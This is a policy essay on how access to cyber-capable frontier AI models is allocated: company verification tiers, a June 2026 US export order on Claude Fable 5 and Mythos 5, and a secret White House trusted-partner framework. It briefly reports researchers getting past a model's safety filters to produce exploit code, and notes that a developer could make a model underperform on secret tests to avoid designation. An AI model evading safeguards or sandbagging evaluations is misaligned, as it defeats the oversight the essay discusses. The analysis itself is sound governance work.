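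OpenAI's approach differed from Glasswing, but less than that sentence implies. OpenAI mostly gave approved users fewer refusals on models the public could already use, whereas Anthropic was sharing a model that nobody else had. But OpenAI also chose who could use its most permissive version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which went first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. American and British government testers received it too. In May, OpenAI gave a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explained that OpenAI had trained the successor mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

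The two companies' arrangements have since become much more alike. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into a Blue and a Red tier. In October Anthropic opened three tiers to applicants and moved the Glasswing members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and the help pages of OpenAI set out the conditions:

| Access tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it allows |
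|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Photo ID or business registration; secure login | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of real testing work, such as professional certificates; background checks on staff | Authorised test attacks, writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government | Test attacks on systems such as power grids |
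| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults on paid plans; organisations | For individuals, an ID check and a physical security key | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Separate approval and stronger verification | Authorised test attacks, specialised security models |

OpenAI tells customers that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access, and it requires a further approval for its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applicants in two days and Red Team applicants in two weeks, although high demand has made Red Team reviews take longer. It sets no target response time for the Specialized tier.

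These rules are a clear improvement on access by invitation. A small testing firm can now read that it needs, for example, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. But a rejected applicant has little recourse. At Anthropic it can reapply after seven days, but the programme's rules provide no appeal. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. At OpenAI, support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it, and people in some regions cannot get approval at all. OpenAI once removed individual users from the Blue tier after discovering a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee that they would get back in.

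### Whether a company should make this choice

Anthropic decided which banks and water companies should get the best defensive tool first, though no legislature had asked it to. It described Mythos Preview as a matter of national security, which makes the model a strategic good, one on which a country's safety partly depends. Governments normally answer to voters and courts for how they share out such goods, whereas Anthropic answers mainly to its owners, and an organisation it turns away can complain only to Anthropic.

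The reply is that defenders needed a head start and nobody else was ready to choose. Releasing the model to everyone would have let criminals use it before many flaws had been repaired, and withholding it from everyone would have left the flaws in place. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. That forecast has held up reasonably well. Epoch AI's Firefox result, which used a model that anyone can download, came six months after the launch. If a government had begun drafting a selection procedure in April, most of the head start might have been gone by the time it finished.

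This reply seems convincing for April, and choosing companies that make widely used software was a sensible way to help people outside the group. But while urgency explains why Anthropic did not wait for a mandate, it doesn't explain why rejected applicants still cannot appeal. Letting an outside reviewer hear their complaints would not have delayed any patches. Anthropic conceded part of the point at the launch, when it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run the work. Eight months later, Anthropic still runs admission, with the US government helping to review the top tier.

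By starting with those who secure critical systems, Glasswing followed half of Forethought's advice on hacking tools. The other half was to have several parties monitor the users. Washington's part in the reviews adds a second monitor, but it creates a difficulty for foreigners. The operator of another country's power grid must now satisfy an American company and the American government before it can test its own defences with the full tool. (The White House has since gone further and begun selecting partners itself.)

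### The developer as first user

Anthropic's staff had the model before any partner did. Anthropic (2026) says it used an early version in February 2026 to search open-source software for flaws. The public first got a model of that class on 9 June, without the hacking skills, between 101 and 128 days later depending on the day in February. Some of this delay is unavoidable because a developer has to test a model before releasing it, but the developer can also use the unreleased model for profitable work.

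A company that controls access to a tool has a conflict of interest when it also competes with the people who want to use it, and drug design shows this best. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it reported that its own protein designers had used the model to speed up parts of their work about tenfold. Nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates, which the company was investigating further. On the same day, it blocked the public from using Fable 5 for most biology and chemistry, though it promised some outside biologists access within weeks and later loosened the filters. The danger of biological weapons is a good reason to keep an unfiltered model from the public, but it doesn't justify letting Anthropic get to promising drugs before a university or drug company that could handle the model just as safely.

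A developer has the same advantage in AI research, because it can use its newest model to build the next one while restricting how customers use it to train rival models. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic slightly limited this advantage. It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the wait in an essay that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown in AI development.

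Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended, and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm to the business. According to the same article, the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

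The 14-day wait slightly reduces Anthropic's advantage as first user. If the wait had applied to Mythos Preview from the start, Anthropic would still have had about three months or more to use the model for research before the public got Fable 5. The wait also covers only research into more capable models, so it would not have delayed the drug designers. But the pause in general releases increases Anthropic's advantage, because during the pause any new frontier model it finishes will be available only to its own staff and to whomever it chooses to admit.

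## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic controlled access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for only three days after launching them on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, requiring a government licence before any foreigner could use either model. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both off for everyone, including Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

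### Eighteen days of restrictions

American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had approved the release, as reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But researchers at Amazon got past the model's filters and had it identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the matter to the White House.

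The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of what followed. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* quotes an official as saying the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Both accounts may be true, since a company could well refuse to withdraw its best product on verbal evidence alone.

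Lutnick's letter covered supply of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). In the order, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore applied to an engineer in Berlin, a student in Boston on a visa and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

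The order did not bar Americans, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It asks only some users for identity documents, and a user's location does not reveal their citizenship. Many requests also come from other companies' software, whose users Anthropic may know nothing about. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, noted that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make the order more unpopular, but Anthropic had few safe alternatives because the order took effect immediately and carried a threat of prosecution.

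| Date | Government decision | Who could use the models in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None; Anthropic launched both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign persons, for both models | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 exempted for listed partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees | Mythos 5: a set of US organisations. Fable 5: no customers |
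| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn for both models | Fable 5: the public again, from 1 July. Mythos 5: still only some partners |

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day during this period. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the government kept some influence after the legal requirement ended, because the company was still coordinating with officials on when its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would regain access to Mythos 5.

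### The legal basis

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export controls on civilian products with military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can make a public rule, which takes time, or send one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to have a licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

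The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a visiting Chinese engineer, the law treats the release as an export to China.

Lutnick cited two grounds. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

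Lawyers called the order novel mainly because it treated the use of a model as an export. BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 stating that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies had widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website. The opinions seem to fit a hosted model well, because structured access lets people use the model without receiving the information inside it.

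Commerce could answer that this distinction is breaking down, because a foreign laboratory can partly copy a hosted model by collecting its answers (distillation). Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this argument weak. Programmers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from the finished version of a program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the finished version. BIS has also said that "theoretical or potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it.

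In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguished three things the government might have been trying to control, including the model weights and dangerous answers. He thought the weights were the easiest to bring under export law, but a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Dangerous answers might also fall under export law if they contained information needed to develop or use something already on the control list, such as software for cyberattacks. To ban all foreign use on that basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible, but he was writing before the letter became public. The letter named the models themselves and no particular kind of answer. By these arguments, Commerce had a fair case for controlling who handles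 the weights but a much weaker one for controlling who sends questions, and nearly everyone affected was in the second group.

The military intelligence ground is also a poor justification for a worldwide ban. Commerce could argue that a ban covering only hostile countries would miss a Russian agent using an account in France. But the agent might equally use an American's account, since the order let Americans keep their access.

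Congress was already considering whether to give BIS power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the bill was waiting in the Senate when Lutnick acted. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, since legislatures sometimes pass laws to settle doubts about powers an agency may already have. The bill was also much narrower than the order in whom it covered. The Senate version applies to users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Office of Senator McCormick (2025). Its main target was Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, though *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, says it could also affect access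 to AI models.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known court challenge to the order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software to help lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Those developers would have lost access even if Anthropic could have sorted its users by nationality.

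Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. It also argued that a model and its answers are informational materials, which a separate statute on emergency economic powers protects from government controls. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would also seek a temporary block. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". This is a strong claim about a model that had been on sale for three days, although a small company in a fast-moving market can fall behind in a few weeks.

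Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's own lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case ended without a ruling on whether Commerce may treat access to a model as an export, so the department could use the same theory again.

Anthropic was not a party to the suit. When The Next Web asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its partnership. A company that needs an agency's permission to sell its best product, and is negotiating with that agency every day, has good reason not to sue it. As a result, the party with the most evidence and the best lawyers may never test the government's power in court. A customer can sue, but loses the reason to continue as soon as the negotiations succeed.

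### How serious the danger was

The government had good reasons to worry. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had itself judged the model too dangerous to release without its filters, so a serious failure of those filters would have given the public that same model. Officials also had some direct knowledge of what the model could do. The same newsletter mentions a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. The warning also came from Amazon, which, as an investor in Anthropic, had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

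One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic had made much the same argument for Project Glasswing in April.

Later evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious this bypass was. Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code, even its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, Chinese intelligence could already get from a Chinese model anything the bypass gave it.

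Anthropic ran these tests itself. It reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that both the original and improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government did not publish the assessment behind the order, so its case is harder to judge. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

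Still, nobody could rule out on 12 June that a worse bypass would follow. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But the same is true of every frontier model with such filters, and Anthropic argued that an industry-wide ban on models with narrow weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases. A better test is whether a bypass gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, which can be checked fairly quickly by comparing the model with others already on sale. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had made such comparisons.

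Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating bypasses. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would probably score low on the first measure. Outsiders need to check the scale because the companies writing it would be rating their own products, but even a rough version would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June.

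Some observers suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. But Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a short list of government-approved partners. Officials were therefore worried about more than one company's models, even if they treated Anthropic more harshly.

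### Licensing by private letter

The letter worked well as an emergency measure. It took a widely available model out of use in one evening, faster than any public rulemaking could have. If the danger had been as grave as officials feared, that speed might have mattered a great deal.

But the procedure gave hardly anyone a chance to catch a mistake. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences. An application to ship a single controlled machine can therefore get a broader review than the order restricting a model used worldwide did. Kessler said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

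Anthropic also had no clear way to get the order lifted. It could apply for a licence or negotiate, but the House members still had to ask what criteria would apply, how long a decision would take and who would make it. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Applicants whom Anthropic rejects from its own security programme could reasonably ask it for the same kind of process.

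Most of the people who lost access were not suspected of anything. They included paying American customers and the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. Rozenshtein warned that restricting foreign employees could even shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the filters. Ordinary customers probably lost little, because older Claude models and competitors' models kept working, and few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. A similar order a year after a launch could do far more damage.

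Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reports that the shutdown made regulation another reason for businesses to keep a second supplier. However, a second American supplier offers limited protection if one government can restrict them all. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push foreign buyers towards alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them. He thinks overly loose controls are also dangerous, and that technical fixes never last.

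A fast procedure could include more safeguards than this one did. A government could suspend a model at once, show the company its evidence the next day (in secret if necessary) and let the suspension lapse after two weeks unless an independent reviewer upheld it. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write standards and a defined process into law. Mayer Brown makes the more modest suggestion that BIS publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that developers can tell in advance whether a model is likely to need a licence.

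Anthropic and the government settled the matter in private. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. It promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing capacity for joint research. It also agreed to work towards a voluntary, industry-wide security standard. Some of this continues work it was already doing with the government, and much of it may well improve safety. But neither the users whose requests the classifier blocks nor the competitors who may come under the standard had a part in the agreement.

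Lutnick reserved the right in the letter of 26 June to change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate with pre-release review, which the president's executive order of 2 June had made voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

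## The White House list of trusted partners

The voluntary review that the congressman asked Kessler about comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The order lets the government first examine models that are unusually good at hacking and then help choose their earliest outside users, the "trusted partners". Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI chose those users themselves, through programmes such as Project Glasswing.

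### What the order provides

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text, in which a new model goes through four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, works with the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model crosses the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for this decision while they are still building the model.
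3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get early access.

The 30 days run before the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have it to themselves, so ordinary customers could wait well over a month. According to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, an earlier draft from May gave the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

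The order says the partners are meant to promote "secure innovation" and better protection of critical infrastructure. It doesn't say how an organisation qualifies, how many there may be or where a rejected one can complain. Another section tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", but gives them no right to demand that help. A final clause, routine in executive orders, rules out any right enforceable in court against the government, so a company left off the list can't rely on the order to sue.

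The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the president could not have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would have blocked an attempt immediately. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves every power that departments already have by law. Commerce claimed an existing power of this kind when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order. The order and the restrictions can be reconciled legally, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer had to consider both.

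The decision could have gone to an agency other than the NSA. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements to show major new models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

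The NSA probably understands hacking better than any civilian agency does. But it also breaks into foreign computers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the review gives agencies time to study a model's offensive uses as well as its defensive ones. The NSA therefore gains something from getting a model first, while also deciding whether that model is dangerous enough for special treatment. Anthropic, as the first user of its own models, has much the same conflict of interest.

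### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The government began to influence the choice of users before it had finished the rules. OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to everyone on 26 June, but it started with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the announcement and a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that began "Bad news". OpenAI said that such arrangements should not become the long-term default.

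Accounts differ on who picked the partners. Semafor called them government-approved, whereas OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government". Sharing a list gives the government less control than submitting it for approval, but the difference may be small if the company expects a government objection to be decisive. On 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

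CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (17 July 2026) went further, citing two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. That denial addresses only part of the report, because approving a release is different from choosing its first users. It is also hard to reconcile with the green light of 8 July, unless OpenAI was free to launch without it.

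Critics with very different politics say the result is effectively a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this criticism on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made it in August, though it accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. Adam Thierer of R Street, which generally favours lighter regulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

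The evidence for this is limited to one forced shutdown, one request and one reported go-ahead, all within a month. The order matters because OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor to switch off two models. Developers also face gentler pressure. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client note from the law firm Skadden, that a developer that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner itself.

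In some ways a request is worse for the company than a licence would be. A licensing law would normally set criteria, and a judge could review decisions made under it. A company that agrees to a request has no decision to appeal, and a customer who loses access as a result is in an even weaker position to challenge it.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to turn the four steps into a working framework. A White House official told Axios that they met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, the White House went through the framework with a selected group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It had no plans to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*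 (2026).

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. Some of them described the framework to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), and Nolan (2026) added details in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

| Question | Reported answer | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk | What counts as state-of-the-art, or as a national security risk |
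| When does the review happen? | When a model is close to launch, for up to 30 days | How long the trusted partners then wait, or keep the model to themselves |
| Who reviews the model? | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who settles a disagreement |
| Who can use it during the review? | Some of the developer's employees, in a high-security environment with detailed logs | How strict the limits on employees are |
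| Who are the trusted partners? | No reported criteria | Whether foreign governments can qualify |

The limits on employees could do real good if they cover all internal use, because they would then reduce a developer's head start for up to 30 days, in drug design as well as AI research. Anthropic's own 14-day wait covers only AI research. But the review comes late, when the developer may already have been using the model for months.

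By September companies were competing for places on the list, although applicants did not know the rules for getting in. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. In the letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they warned that a lack of accountability would probably cost the government public trust. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) linked a lawsuit against federal agencies to claims that the framework could conceal corruption. In October Democrats pressed the White House again about the framework (Gold, 2026,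 *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

None of this had worked by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments among the matters still unknown. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent criticisms.)

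The administration's public activity has since concerned how AI companies are overseen, not who gets a model early. At the end of September it signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". Officials met the signatories on 3 December. Each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim for a board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

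As of early December 2026, the programme appears to be operating under rules that the White House has not released. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put stronger models on general sale since the summer, so the government has evidently not stopped public releases. But customers cannot tell whether those models went through the 30-day review or who got access to them first.

### The exemption for open models

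In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August that the review would exclude open models, which usually cost less to use. Sources told Axios that the framework includes an explicit statement that it does not restrict open models after their release.

The exemption makes sense for the last of the four steps, because nobody can draw up a list of approved users for a file that anyone can download. But the fact that anyone can download an open-weight model is a reason against exempting it from the earlier steps, because its developer has only until release to find a problem.

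As Nolan notes, the exemption also leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies would probably not have volunteered for a review by an American spy agency anyway, so the loss to security is smaller than it seems.

The exemption matters more to American developers of open models, and they can't be sure whether it helps them. They face fewer obstacles than OpenAI or Anthropic and may catch up faster. But buyers might start to treat the review as a seal of approval and prefer closed models that have passed it. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model for review. A published rule that let them volunteer would remove most of their disadvantage with buyers without creating new obstacles.

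### Why officials might want priority and secrecy

The case for giving defenders priority is the one Anthropic made for Glasswing, and a government has further advantages. Officials have secret information about which systems foreign spies are attacking. They can also look after organisations that no AI company would consider important customers, several of which the order names. A government is also accountable to voters, who can at least remove a president.

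The government can also coordinate repairs. Under the order, the Treasury and other agencies set up a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws, decide which to repair first and distribute the patches. CNBC reported that it had launched in July. Glasswing showed the need for this by finding flaws much faster than maintainers could patch them. A clearinghouse that reduced the backlog would arguably help most hospitals more than early access to a model. The Congressional Research Service cautions that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse for the 2027 budget year, and that a central store of sensitive information about flaws would attract attackers.

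The review also leaves defenders less time to prepare. If open models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, and keep advancing during the review, a full 30 days uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the time before attackers can download a comparable model. Only government systems get some protection during that month.

Secrecy is harder to defend as a whole, although parts of it are reasonable. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid designation. The questions might also reveal hacking methods that the NSA uses. Even a list of partners' names would help thieves find the companies that held an unreleased hacking tool.

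None of these reasons applies to the entry rules. Examination boards, for example, publish the syllabus while keeping the questions secret. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the conditions for their own security programmes, without any obvious harm. The order requires only the testing process to be classified. It neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework, so the White House could release most of it now. The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its plans in August.

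### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, has raised three objections to this kind of selective access: fragmentation, exclusion and capture. Events since June are relevant to all three.

Fragmentation here means that countries stop sharing models and tests. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The stated reason was that "they're American companies". Delaying the British tests by a month would do modest harm, but if the Institute could not test before launch, everyone would lose a useful check, since it was the team that had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The law firm Ropes & Gray sees a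 similar difficulty for foreign developers, whose own governments may object if they hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

Exclusion affects far more organisations, and it does more harm because the models are general-purpose. The order justifies early access by the needs of cyber defence, but GPT-5.6 also writes ordinary software, analyses documents and does many other kinds of paid work. A bank that gets such a model to protect its network could also use it to compete with banks that were excluded. This advantage probably explains much of the demand that The Information describes. Officials could reduce the problem by allowing partners to use an early model only for security work, which the provider could check from its logs. No report of the framework mentions such a limit.

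Capture is the danger that those with influence over the list use it for their own benefit. One version concerns the large AI companies. The coalition that wrote to the White House argues that secrecy favours these companies because they have seen the rules, while smaller competitors have to guess (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

This charge is partly right. A small developer whose models are far from the frontier loses little, since the review will probably never apply to it. The secrecy hurts a company that is about to catch up, because it must plan a launch and reassure investors without knowing whether its next model will cross the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least discussed the framework with the people who wrote it. But these two companies also bear most of the delay, so the framework is not purely an advantage for them.

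Politicians could also misuse the list. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out its Democratic counterpart, or that delays one company's model to help another in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But because the rules and the partners are both secret, outsiders could not easily detect such abuse, and an honest administration would struggle to prove that it had done nothing wrong. Forethought advised giving strategic abilities to all political parties at once, and a public rule requiring this would not weaken security.

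Publishing criteria would not prevent all favouritism, because officials can apply a vague criterion however they like. Written reasons for rejections, and a reviewer outside the White House with clearance to see secret evidence, would do more to prevent it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA could still run the hacking tests for such an agency without deciding how to act on the results.

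### Judging models instead of users

The EU, by contrast, gives officials access to models through a published statute, the AI Act, which binds developers whether or not they volunteer and carries what Levi and colleagues call significant penalties. The European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, can demand documents from a developer. The AI Office can also evaluate a model when the documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk, and the Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission must state the legal basis and reasons for such a request. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's fines.

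On paper, these powers are stronger than anything in the American order, which relies on consent. They are also easier to contest, because a developer knows who is asking, under which article and what happens if it refuses. But they govern what officials may do with a model and don't create a list of favoured customers, so they don't give a European hospital, for example, earlier access.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed regulation modelled on aviation, which would be closer to the European approach and would judge models, not users. An aviation authority checks an aircraft's design against published standards, and the manufacturer can then sell it to any airline. Under a similar system for AI, the government would no longer have a reason to decide which bank gets a model first. Developers would also have a definite test to pass, whereas the present framework relies on undefined terms.

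The comparison fits less well for a model that is safe with defenders but dangerous in general use, as Anthropic considered Mythos Preview to be. A regulator that judged only the model would have to ban it, and lose the repairs defenders could make with it, or approve it with conditions on who may use it. Aviation authorities license pilots as well as certifying aircraft. The requirements are public, anyone may attempt the examinations, and a rejected candidate can usually appeal. A licence for users of hacking models could work the same way.

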